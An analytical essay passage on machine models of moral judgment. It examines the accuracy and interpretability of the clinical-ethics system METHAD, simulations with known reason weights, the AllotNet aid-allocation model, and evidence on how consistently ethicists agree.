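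| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
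| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to about 52 of the 69 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 65% to 85%. Training ten models per split averages out randomness in the search, but it does not add cases. Meier and colleagues print "± 0.20" next to the overall figure. This equals the average of the spreads they report for the seven case types, weighted by the number of cases, so it does not measure the uncertainty of the overall accuracy. The scores for single case types are much less certain, and three mental health cases are too few to support any conclusion.

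The 69 cases may not be independent. The team augmented its small dataset with copies of the original cases, each with only one value changed, which helps the search identify the factors that affect the verdict. The main article doesn't specify whether the 69 include these copies, or whether a copy always stayed on the same side of a split as its original.

Balancing the splits by case type would not keep copies with their originals. If the program assigned copies like any other case, a test case with one altered copy would have that copy in the training set about two thirds of the time. With two copies, the chance that at least one was in the training set would be about 90%. The model would then be tested on patients very similar to ones it was trained on, which tends to inflate the score. Copies would also increase the uncertainty. If the 69 cases were really 23 originals with two copies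 each, and the model tended to get all three cases in a group right or all three wrong, the interval would run from about 57% to 93%.

The score could also be inflated if most labels gave the same verdict, and the article does not report how many favoured treatment. If 55% did, METHAD's 75% is a clear improvement on always recommending treatment. If 70% did, always recommending treatment would match about 48 cases, only four fewer than METHAD, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Meier writes that patient autonomy pointed towards treatment in the vast majority of training cases, so it is plausible that most labels favoured treatment. This isn't certain, because the dataset also includes cases of futile treatment and of withdrawing treatment, where one would expect many labels to be against treatment.

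### The patient who refuses

Early on, METHAD made errors on the kind of case that MedEthEx was designed for. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, its outputs were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 above the label. If the label was 0.1, for example, the output would be between 0.4 and 0.7, so in some cases METHAD advised treating the patient against their will. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will certainly die.

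Meier and colleagues trace the error to their training cases. In many of these, a treatment was expected to extend life greatly with few side effects, and the label strongly favoured treatment. Meier adds in 2026 that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and benefit nearly always supported the same decision, and that there were too few refusals for the algorithm to learn that autonomy can overrule benefit.

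The invented map from earlier shows how this can happen. Two candidate versions of it differ only in the link from autonomy to the recommendation, which is −0.9 in the original and a weaker −0.4 in the other. In this example, the ethicists' label is 0.9 when the patient accepts the treatment and 0.1 when a competent patient refuses it.

| | Label | Strong link (−0.9) | Weak link (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
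| Patient accepts | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Competent patient refuses | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Mean deviation, equal numbers of each | | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Mean deviation, three acceptances per refusal | | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With equal numbers of both cases, the strong link fits better. With three acceptances for every refusal, the weak link fits better, although it gives the wrong verdict on every refusal. The ethicists' opinion is the same in both datasets, which differ only in how often each case occurs.

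A map with more links may be able to fit both kinds of case, and METHAD apparently could. The team fixed the fault by adding variations of cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. In the example case they later published, the final output is against treating a competent patient who refuses.

The repair shows that the number of refusals in the training data acts as a hidden moral weight. Textbook authors include a case because it is instructive or famous, which has little to do with how much autonomy should count. MedEthEx did not have this problem. Inductive logic programming has to satisfy every example, so a single religious refusal was enough to produce a clause that protects fully autonomous decisions. A genetic algorithm that minimises average error can sacrifice a rare case to improve its fit on common ones. (The reverse is that one mislabelled case can give an inductive logic program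 a bad clause, while a genetic algorithm may just average it away.)

The team could recognise the fault because ethicists largely agree on the right answer. If the same imbalance had affected a contested question, such as how much a teenager's refusal should count, no one could have called the output an error just by looking at it, and adding cases until the output changed would have meant taking a side.

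The repair also makes the table's best score, 92% on refusals, harder to interpret. The article describes the repair before it reports the test scores, so these probably come from the repaired dataset. If so, the team had already seen the model fail on refusals and had added examples to fix it. The 92% then shows that the repair worked, but it is weaker evidence of how METHAD would handle a type of case for which nobody had adjusted the data.

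### More links than cases

Each split leaves about 46 cases for training, and METHAD has 54 links to set. A linear system with 54 unknowns and 46 equations has at least eight free unknowns if it has a solution. This count doesn't strictly apply to a fuzzy cognitive map, which is not linear, and the bounded weights and any extra altered copies restrict the choice further. But it suggests that quite different sets of weights could fit the labels about equally well, as (10,21) and (10,29) did in the earlier example with two weights.

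If so, repeated runs on the same cases should produce models that disagree about new patients, and the published scores show that they did. Each test set contained one of the three mental health cases, and ten models judged it, for a total of 30 verdicts. If the ten models had agreed on every case, the score for mental health cases would have been 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. It was 27%, or 8 correct verdicts out of 30, so models with the same map and the same training cases gave opposite advice on at least one patient.

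The ten models also disagreed on at least one of the nine cases of futile treatment. If they had agreed on every case, the number of correct verdicts out of 90 would have been a multiple of ten, but 60% were correct, which is 54. The advice a doctor received in a case where the models disagreed would depend on which one the hospital had installed.

This weakens the case for METHAD's interpretability. Meier and colleagues chose a fuzzy cognitive map over a deep neural network partly because every node and link has a readable meaning. Someone can check whether the sign and strength of the fitted weights match what ethicists suggest. But if ten runs produce ten different sets of weights, a strong link from advance directives to autonomy in one set may be an accident of the search. A link that keeps its sign and roughly its size in all ten models would be better evidence, though only about these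 labels. The team had the models needed for this comparison, but the main article does not include it.

People who fit these maps in other fields have run into related problems. Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, warns that updating a map purely from data may make it drift away from clinically meaningful relations, and proposes that experts correct the weights. Bernard, Cussat-Blanc and Giabbanelli (2023), in *Fast Generation of Heterogeneous Mental Models from Longitudinal Data*, used an evolutionary algorithm to fit a separate map to each person's data. Their method was accurate and fast, but they report that it cannot yet handle very noisy datasets. If an expert corrected METHAD's weights, the weights would stay sensible by that expert's standards. But where ethicists disagree about a weight, the correction would replace a value that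 the search reached by chance with one expert's opinion.

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean had earlier proposed evolving a moral model without a hand-drawn map. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* outlines an agent that starts with a set of dispositional traits and moral data describing how people typically behave, and learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. They recommend neuroevolution, in which a program breeds artificial neural networks much as METHAD's program breeds sets of weights. They wanted to make as few ethical assumptions as possible, and their design avoids choosing principles and links in advance, but it relies even more on the data. Typical behaviour is not always right, yet the agent is supposed to act consistently with its training set in new situations. The nodes of an ordinary neural network also have no assigned meaning, so an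 ethicist would find it harder to notice if the network gave too little weight to refusals.

### Critics and later work

Meier, Hein and colleagues' project page, *METHAD*, lists 26 authors or teams who have commented on the system. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* analysed 44 publications on the subject, most of which refer either to METHAD or to the Patient Preference Predictor, an earlier proposal for estimating what incapacitated patients would want. Only one of the 44 was based on empirical research, so the debate has produced many reasons for and against such systems but very little new evidence about how well they work.

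Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, question METHAD's choice of moral features by comparing it with the ADC model, which holds that people judge an action by the agent's character, the deed itself and its consequences. METHAD's inputs describe the patient and the treatment, not the character or motives of the person deciding. If two committees disagree because one distrusts a surrogate's motives, METHAD can record how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes but not whether she stands to inherit.

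Sauerbrei and her co-authors doubt that anyone needs METHAD and find its benefit unclear. They draw on the idea of "technical sweetness", the attraction of an elegant technical problem regardless of how useful its solution is.

The team replied to the commentaries in October 2022 with *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, the team sorts them into concrete criticism of how it developed METHAD and the more general question of whether anyone should use such systems. The two are connected because whether a hospital should use an adviser depends partly on whose views the adviser reproduces, and the team settled that when it chose the labels.

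Meier and colleagues did not intend METHAD to run unsupervised in the foreseeable future. They suggested using it to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases not important or controversial enough for a committee. The second use would keep it away from many contested cases, somewhat like the Andersons' policy for autonomous machines. The original plan was even closer to that policy. IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), the page of the Munich institute that funded the work, describes test cases in which "there exists a common understanding about the permissible resolutions".

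METHAD seems to have no larger successor. The IEAI lists the project as finished. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) describes the same system but adds no new dataset or results. In 2026, Meier still gives its accuracy on unseen cases as 75%. He calls this a good result for a first pilot study, but thinks that clinical use would require much higher agreement and that real decisions are best left to humans for now.

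The team wrote in 2022 that making the recommendations more robust would take hundreds of new cases. Their estimate is reasonable, since narrowing the margin of error from ten percentage points to five would take about 290 independent cases in total. But if each new case again had a single label from a textbook or a forecast, the larger dataset would only give a more precise estimate of how well METHAD predicts those labels. The team would also need several ethicists to judge each case separately, recording both their own verdict and their prediction of a committee's decision, to find out how much of the remaining error comes from disagreement among ethicists.

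## Simulations in which the correct weights are known

When METHAD's verdict differs from a label, its score doesn't show why. The genetic algorithm may have stopped at poor weights, the map may lack a link, or the label may be one that many ethicists would reject. To avoid this problem, some researchers choose the correct weights themselves, use a program to compute the correct verdicts in many made-up cases, and fit a model to those verdicts without giving it the weights. They can then compare the model with the weights they chose, which nobody can do with real ethicists.

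Alcaraz and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2024 and concluded that their method handles wrong and inconsistent labels well enough to be used on real-world data. If that is also true of labels from ethicists who disagree, fitting moral models is much less difficult.

### Reasons and the facts that modify them

Their model follows an account of morality that many philosophers accept, in which a reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, and each reason has a weight. As with Ross's prima facie duties, a reason still counts when it is outweighed. On this account, ethical theories differ mainly in which facts they treat as reasons. For example, a utilitarian counts only consequences, while Ross also counts promises.

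Other facts matter only because they change the weight of a reason. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it completely. Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate this with a piece of cake. In a slightly adapted version, a man has promised his mother to eat the cake she gave him. He is now on a video call with her, his hungry niece is sitting next to him, and he must either eat the cake or give it to the girl. The weights are simply stipulated:

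| Fact | What it does | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| He promised to eat the cake | reason for eating it | 2 |
| He would enjoy it | reason for eating it | 2 |
| His niece is hungry | reason for giving it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | reason for giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy earlier that day | reason against giving it to her | 3 |
| She sincerely regrets the theft | attenuates the theft | 2 |
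| His mother releases him from the promise | undercuts the promise | 3 |

The default weight is what a reason weighs when nothing modifies it. The simplest of the paper's four formulas for the final weight is additive:

final weight = max(0, default weight + final weights of its amplifiers − final weights of its attenuators)

If an undercutter with a positive weight applies, the final weight is 0. Amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters can themselves have modifiers, so the program starts with the facts that nothing else acts on and works towards the reasons.

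Each option's score is then the total final weight of the reasons for it minus the total final weight of the reasons against it. The options with the highest score are permissible and all others are forbidden. If only one option is permissible, it is required.

In the example, the promise drops to 0 because the mother has released her son from it. Only his enjoyment is left, so eating the cake scores 2. The niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, so giving her the cake scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and he is required to give it to her. Leaving out one or both of the modifying facts changes the verdict:

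| What has happened | Eating | Giving | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither release nor regret | 4 | 2 | eating |
| Release only | 2 | 2 | both |
| Regret only | 4 | 4 | both |
| Release and regret | 2 | 4 | giving |

The other three formulas multiply and divide by the modifiers in different ways. All four reduce the weight of the theft to exactly 1 here, but they can give different results in other cases. For example, an attenuator of weight 3 reduces a reason of weight 3 to 0 under the additive formula and to 0.75 under the other three.

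The rule about permissible options forbids everything except the best. But many people think some acts are good but go beyond what duty requires. Streit, one of the paper's three authors, handles such acts with a different model in the doctoral thesis *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024). In that model, some reasons can justify an action without requiring it.

### Searching for the hidden weights

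The program creates a moral truth by generating a large random graph, a diagram of all the considerations and what each of them acts on. The graph has five options, and each consideration has a weight between 0 and 5. Each case is a random part of this graph, as if only some of the facts were true. The program applies the weights to each case and labels it with the resulting set of permissible options. The model being fitted receives the graph and the labels but not the weights.

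A genetic algorithm then searches for weights that reproduce the labels. It has only ten candidates, and every weight in every candidate starts at 2.5, so cross-over has no effect until mutation has changed some of the weights. Mutation replaces one weight in a candidate with a random number between 0 and 5. The fitness function counts the training cases in which a candidate returns exactly the labelled set of permissible options. The search runs for up to 100 generations.

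Alcaraz and colleagues used 500 cases in each run, 200 for training and 300 for validation, and averaged the results over 20 runs. With 50 considerations, the fitted models gave the correct verdict in about 90% of the validation cases. With 100 considerations, accuracy was well above 80%. These results are impressive because the program was trained on only 200 cases per run, and 50 considerations can combine into more than a quadrillion different cases if the graph consists only of reasons.

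The second experiment used each of the four formulas both to generate labels and to fit models, which makes 16 combinations. Average accuracy was between 90.3% and 95.7% in all of them, so using the wrong formula did little harm. When the additive formula generated the labels, models using that formula were the least accurate, at 90.3%, while models using the other three scored around 93%. The additive formula with the hidden weights would score 100% on these labels, so the shortfall of about ten points comes from the small training set or the search, not from the form of the model.

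Alcaraz and colleagues call the small effect of the formula good news. It is good news for predicting verdicts, but it also means that high accuracy is poor evidence about how reasons combine. Whether a strong attenuator can silence a reason completely is a real moral question, yet models with formulas that allow this scored about as well on the same labels as models with formulas that don't.

Accuracy is even weaker evidence about individual weights, and the four experiments measure only the accuracy of verdicts. Some weights can't be recovered from verdicts. For example, the mother's release has weight 3, but a weight of 0.1 would cancel the promise just as completely, so no verdict about the cake could show which is correct.

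### How much the graph contributes

The third experiment tested how noise in the training labels affects accuracy. Before training, the program took each training case and, with a fixed probability, replaced the correct set of permissible options with a random set. The validation labels stayed correct. Accuracy hardly changed as the noise increased, although Alcaraz and colleagues had expected it to fall rapidly. The scores with clean labels in this table come from the second experiment, and the equal weights come from a fourth.

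| Formula | Equal weights, no training | Clean labels | 10% random | 20% random | 30% random | 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| First mixed formula | 72.6% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Second mixed formula | 72.5% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% | 94.2% |

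They suspected that much of the accuracy came from the graph itself. To check, they skipped training, set every weight to 2.5 and averaged the accuracy over 1,000 runs. These untrained models still got 62% to 73% of the cases right, whereas guessing at random among the five options would be right at most about a fifth of the time.

The cake example shows how this is possible. Suppose every weight in it is 2.5. With neither the release nor the regret, eating scores 5 and giving scores 2.5. Both score 2.5 with only the release, and both score 5 with only the regret. With the release and the regret together, eating scores 2.5 and giving scores 5. The verdict is correct in all four versions. Someone who knows which facts matter, in which direction, and what cancels what can often get the answer by counting.

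Alcaraz and colleagues estimate that good weights contribute only 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. The contribution appears even smaller in their tables, where models trained on clean labels score 22 to 28 points higher than untrained ones. Their estimate is closer to the gap between the untrained models' scores and a perfect score.

All of this depends on the program having the correct graph, which it did in every experiment. With real cases, someone has to draw the graph first, and Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that professional ethicists could do so for well-understood areas. But if ethical theories differ mainly in which facts they count as reasons, ethicists from different schools will draw different graphs. They are then most likely to disagree about the part of the model that matters most to its results, and fitting cannot settle that disagreement.

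The random cases may also be easier than real ones. When one option has four reasons in its favour and another has none, almost any weights give the right answer. People usually ask ethicists about cases in which the reasons are close to balanced, so the exact weights matter more. It would also be useful to test METHAD with equal weights, by giving all 54 links the same strength, keeping the signs that its ethicists would expect, and seeing how much of the 75% remains.

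### Random errors and factions

The graph explains why an untrained model does fairly well, but not why the trained models lost almost nothing when 40% of their labels were random. They probably lost so little because random labels don't favour any particular set of weights.

Five options can form 31 non-empty sets. If the program draws its random labels evenly from these, 26 of the 31 mark two or more options as permissible. To match such a label, a candidate has to give those options exactly the same score, which rarely happens with finely graded weights unless no consideration bears on those options. Hardly any candidate can gain fitness from these labels, so they have little influence on the search. The remaining random labels each mark a single option as permissible, but not the same one in similar cases. With 40% noise, the program is in effect learning from 120 good labels instead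 of 200, and 120 seem to be enough.

By contrast, ethicists who weigh refusals differently disagree in the same direction in case after case. The two ethicists from the earlier treatment example can illustrate the difference, using hypothetical numbers rather than experimental results. Suppose benefit and refusal each range from 1 to 5, which gives 25 cases. The first ethicist, with weights (2,5), recommends treatment in three of them, and the second, with weights (1,1), in ten. They agree on 18 cases and disagree on seven. Ten people each label every case, which gives 250 labels. Six of them always follow the first ethicist's weights. The other four toss a coin for every case in one version of the simulation and always follow the second ethicist's weights in the other.

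| | Coin tossers | Faction |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that (2,5) matches in the 18 agreed cases | 144 | 180 |
| Labels that (1,1) matches in the 18 agreed cases | 144 | 180 |
| Labels that (2,5) matches in the 7 contested cases | 56 | 42 |
| Labels that (1,1) matches in the 7 contested cases | 14 | 28 |
| Total for (2,5) | 200 | 222 |
| Total for (1,1) | 158 | 208 |

(The numbers for the coin tossers are averages.)

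The first ethicist's weights fit best in both simulations, but their lead falls from 42 labels when four people toss coins to 14 when there is a faction. With the faction, the best model matches 89% of the labels, compared with 80% with the coin tosses, even though 40% of the panel reject its verdict in more than a quarter of the cases. A researcher who judged the labels by how well a model fits them would therefore prefer those from the divided panel.

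The winner is also much easier to change with a faction than with coin tossers. Replacing two of the six people in the majority with two who share the minority's view makes (1,1) win by 222 to 208. But even if nine of the ten people tossed coins, (2,5) would still match an average of 5.5 of the ten labels in each case, and enough cases would make its lead clear. More cases don't help against a faction, because they only show more precisely which side has more members on the panel.

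Alcaraz and colleagues could run this test with very little new code by computing 40% of the training labels from a second set of hidden weights. Scoring the result would be harder. In their noise experiment, the validation labels are correct because the experimenters decided what the truth was. With two sets of weights, they would have to report accuracy separately for each side or declare one side right.

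So the inference from "robust to noise" to "fit for real-world data" holds only for errors such as slips of the pen. Tolerating those is still useful, and GenEth cannot do it. Alcaraz and colleagues write that they would like to investigate how good and how consistent experts' data would be, and that they are optimistic about it. They add in their ethical statement that the framework is not ready for any real-world application and that nobody has tested it on real-world data.

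No such test seems to have followed. In a November 2024 conference abstract, Alcaraz and colleagues repeated that the framework can handle "highly noisy, and even inconsistent data" and said their talk would include new empirical results, but didn't report them. In the last part of his thesis, defended a month later, Streit builds a learning system on the same model of reasons and tests its accuracy and robustness, but the thesis abstract doesn't mention labels from ethicists.

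Alcaraz has since worked on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward, including in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). Alcaraz and Ceci describe an agent with two adjustable parameters, reluctance and prudence. Changing them makes the agent behave more like a utilitarian or more like a deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rules. Whoever sets the parameters chooses between the moral views, so this line of work does not address how to learn from a divided panel.

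### AllotNet and its planted disagreement

A simulation can also include disagreement from the start. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model meant to learn how people in different cultures would distribute scarce humanitarian aid. Its training data will eventually come from Allot, an online study in six languages in which participants work through 27 dilemmas. Nowak points out that with real judgments "any model output is a hypothesis", so he first wrote an answer key and generated an artificial population from it.

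This population has eight moral types, each with its own weights for seven criteria of fair distribution, and five regional groups, in which the types occur in different proportions. Nowak also planted biases. Some criteria count for more in one region than in another, some kinds of recipients get an advantage or disadvantage, and a minority of the population strongly favours people like themselves. The simulated participants produced about 98 million usable choices.

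AllotNet contains eight lists of weights, called "experts" after a common machine learning design, the mixture of experts, and not after the ethicists. A second component, the gate, uses information about the participant to set how much each list counts. If the gate assigns someone 70% to one list and 30% to another, an option that scores 2 on the first list and −1 on the second gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. A small neural network adds a correction, and the model gives options with higher totals a higher probability of being chosen.

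This part of the model passed all eight checks that Nowak ran on it. Averaged over the population, the fitted weights put the seven criteria in the planted order. The cosine similarity between the fitted and planted weights, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, was 0.997. Both regional differences were in the right direction, although one was larger than the planted value and passed only because the pass mark was low. The bias towards people like oneself showed up mainly in one of the eight lists, as it should if only a minority has it.

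The model also had to infer the moral types, since it wasn't given each participant's type. If each participant is assigned to the list that counts most for them, and each list is matched with the type most common in it, about 84% of sessions end up with the correct type. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and around 0 for a random one, was 0.67. Most of the confusion was between two pairs of types.

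AllotNet recovered the average weights almost perfectly but predicted only 71% of individual choices, far less than the 90% or more that Alcaraz and colleagues report. Nowak had made his simulated people somewhat erratic, so even a perfect model could not have predicted all their choices. The two studies show that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model recovers the weights, since a model with the wrong formula can predict 93% of verdicts while one with nearly the right weights can predict only 71%.

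Readers cannot check most of the details yet. Nowak withholds the names of the criteria, the planted and recovered weights for each, the size and direction of the biases, and several of the pass marks. The study's registration is under embargo until August 2030 because participants who knew the scoring might answer differently. That is a sensible reason, but until the embargo ends, the claim that AllotNet recovered the planted differences depends on summary statistics and Nowak's account.

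The test also favoured the model. The artificial people add up weighted criteria, as the model does, and there are eight types of them for the model's eight lists. Nowak acknowledges this, and notes that success with strongly planted differences doesn't show that the model would find weaker ones. AllotNet has not been trained on any real judgments. The real study will provide only several thousand comparisons for each subgroup, but the small correction network alone would need about 118,000 choices by the rule of thumb he cites, which is at least 50 observations per weight. He therefore plans to compare AllotNet on the real data with an established statistical model that suits small samples better.

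It would also be hard to find factions among ethicists this way, because the gate's inputs are things like a participant's language, country, assigned role, speed of answering, confidence and rate of skipping questions, and not their moral choices. These inputs work in the simulation because Nowak gave each moral type its own style of answering and made some types more common in certain regions. But two philosophers in the same department may hold opposite views about promises and still share a language, a country and much the same answering habits. AllotNet would then assign them nearly the same mixture of weights and predict nearly the same verdicts for both.

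## Surveys and experiments on whether ethicists agree

Nowak could choose how much the people in his simulation disagreed, but researchers working with real ethicists have to measure how often different ethicists give the same verdict on a case, and how often one ethicist gives the same verdict when asked again or in a different way. Both rates limit how accurate a fitted model can be.

### What philosophers answered in 2020

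The broadest evidence comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online questionnaire that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Only a minority were ethicists. Normative ethics, with 358 people, was the third most common specialism after epistemology and metaphysics.

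No general theory of ethics has majority support. Among respondents, 37% endorsed virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, 32% endorsed deontology, and 31% endorsed consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results. Respondents could endorse more than one theory, and about 15% gave a combined answer. Among all respondents, 25% chose virtue ethics alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 20% deontology alone.

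They agree more about particular cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Here 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge will save the five on the track below. Here 22% would push him and 56% would not.

In each case, more than a fifth of respondents took neither side. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*, the results page for the first case, shows that 7.7% were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 5.1% found the question too unclear to answer. A yes/no label cannot record any of these answers. On METHAD's scale from 0 to 1, all three groups might enter 0.5, although undecided respondents may think there is a correct answer and those who see no fact of the matter do not.

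Specialists in ethics may not agree any more than other philosophers do. When Bourget and Chalmers's survey asked whether it is permissible to eat meat, 44.9% of all respondents favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics. With about 350 specialists, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. Bourget and Chalmers also cite a 2021 study with a larger gap, in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. In both studies, a large share of the ethicists disagreed with the more popular answer.

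Respondents to the survey also disagreed about assumptions behind the fitted models. GenEth and MedEthEx express morality as general principles, but 34% of respondents favoured moral particularism, which denies that morality depends on such principles. Balancing medical principles may also require a shared theory of what is good for people, which philosophers lack. About 53% thought that several things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them, 19% favoured the satisfaction of desires and 13% favoured pleasure or other experiences.

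### The most that one verdict can match

Suppose ten judges split seven to three on a case. Whatever verdict a model returns, at most 70% of them will agree with it. If the judges split 10–0, 9–1, 7–3 and 6–4 on four cases, the best possible model matches an average of

(100% + 90% + 70% + 60%) / 4 = 80%

of their verdicts. This is the agreement ceiling. Better fitting or more training cases cannot raise it. A model can exceed it only by giving different verdicts for different judges, which requires knowing whose verdict it is supposed to predict.

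Bourget and Chalmers's counts let us calculate a ceiling for their six survey questions about what people may or should do. The table leaves out respondents who took neither side.

| Question | More common answer | Share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | permissible | 86% |
| Trolley problem | switch | 83% |
| Capital punishment | impermissible | 81% |
| Human genetic engineering | permissible | 77% |
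| Footbridge | don't push | 72% |
| Eating meat | permissible | 52% |
| Average | | 75% |

Including the people who took neither side lowers the average from 75% to 65%. The 75% matches METHAD's accuracy on unseen cases only by coincidence, since the survey's questions are not clinical and several are well known because people disagree about them. But on questions this contested, 75% would be the best score any model could achieve against individual judges.

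The ceiling disappears if researchers take a majority vote before they score the model. In the example with ten judges, a model that always returns the majority's verdict scores 100%, even though the average judge rejects a fifth of its verdicts. GenEth's answers never contradicted the majority of its panel. Its 88% agreement was therefore the highest that any fixed set of answers could have reached with those five ethicists, and the remaining 12% came entirely from disagreement among them.

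Comparing a model with a human expert is also an easier test than it looks. In the case with the seven-to-three split, two judges picked at random agree 53% of the time (24 of the 45 possible pairs). A model that returns the majority's verdict matches 70% of the judges. It predicts an expert's verdict better than a second expert does because it never gives the minority's verdict.

Researchers can find the ceiling for clinical cases by giving many ethics consultants descriptions of the same patients. In 1993, Fox and Stocking published a survey in JAMA that asked consultants about patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no awareness. Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed it up in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*. This work covers a single condition, so it cannot supply a ceiling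 for METHAD's 69 varied cases, but Meier and colleagues could send those cases to consultants too. If the average split were about 78 to 22, better fitting could hardly improve METHAD any further.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of the cases

A person's moral verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers are less prone to this than other people. They presented pairs of similar cases in different orders. Some pairs were trolley problems, and others compared drunk drivers who did or did not kill someone, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with not offering one's own. Philosophers' verdicts depended on the order about as much as those of the two comparison groups.

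The philosophers in the first experiment might have answered carelessly or had no settled opinion, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) designed a second, described in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, to give expertise every chance to help. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specialising in ethics.

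All participants judged a case in which diverting a runaway boxcar saves five people and kills one. In random order with this case, they also judged one of two others: one in which the agent pushes a man into the boxcar's path, or one in which the agent pulls a lever that drops him into it through a trapdoor. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

An earlier draft of the paper, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gives the size of the effects and describes its regression analyses as tentative. The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when participants saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when participants saw that case first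 to 5.2 when they saw it second. Apparently, people who have just condemned pushing someone tend to carry some of that condemnation over to diverting the boxcar.

The order also affected how many people gave both cases in a pair the same rating:

| Participants and cases | Diverting first | Diverting second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
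| Ethics professors, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |
| Philosophers claiming expertise and a stable opinion, either pair | 35% | 49% |

The shift was 30 percentage points among the ethics professors and 10 among the other philosophers. This comparison includes only 99 ethics professors, so we shouldn't conclude from it that specialising in ethics makes people more suggestible, but there is no sign that it protects them. The last row contains just 73 people, too few to tell whether their shift was smaller than average or even real.

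Asking people to reflect did not detectably reduce the effect of order either. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. This doubled the median response time for the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds, and made participants less likely to rate the two cases the same. Philosophers spend much longer on an article, and careful committees on a patient, so the experiment does not rule out that longer deliberation would help.

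The same participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", and others read how many would "die". In the first scenario participants saw, the wording alone reversed the majority choice among both philosophers and non-philosophers. Among philosophers, 79% of those who read about deaths chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who read about people saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

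The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these choices may be rational. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the safe programme is more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect in the second scenario each participant saw, which used the opposite wording from the first. In that scenario the difference almost vanished, with 60% choosing the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 56% when it was about people saved. This is a good reply, though they accept that someone may find another rational explanation.

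A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that professional philosophers judged a moral scenario differently depending on whether it cast them as the person acting or as an observer. Non-philosophers showed a difference of about the same size, but in the opposite direction.

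Researchers who collect labels from ethicists can deal with order effects fairly easily by giving each panel member the cases in a different random order, so that the shifts largely cancel out in the average. If all the members read the cases in the same order, their judgments will tend to shift in the same direction, and a larger panel will not correct this. Wording effects are harder to deal with because every case has to be worded somehow. Researchers could write two versions of a case and give each to half of the panel. A large difference between the halves would show that the label depends on the description as well as on the ethicists' views.

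### Asking the same person again

The order experiments compare groups of people, so they do not show how often an individual's verdict would change. Measuring that requires asking the same person the same question at least twice.

Some philosophers answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020. Among them, net support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points relative to the average for all answers to the same question. Bourget and Chalmers say this tends to confirm the impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But the net change can be small even when many people change their minds. If 100 people had moved from "switch" to "don't switch" and another 100 had moved the other way, the net change would be zero.

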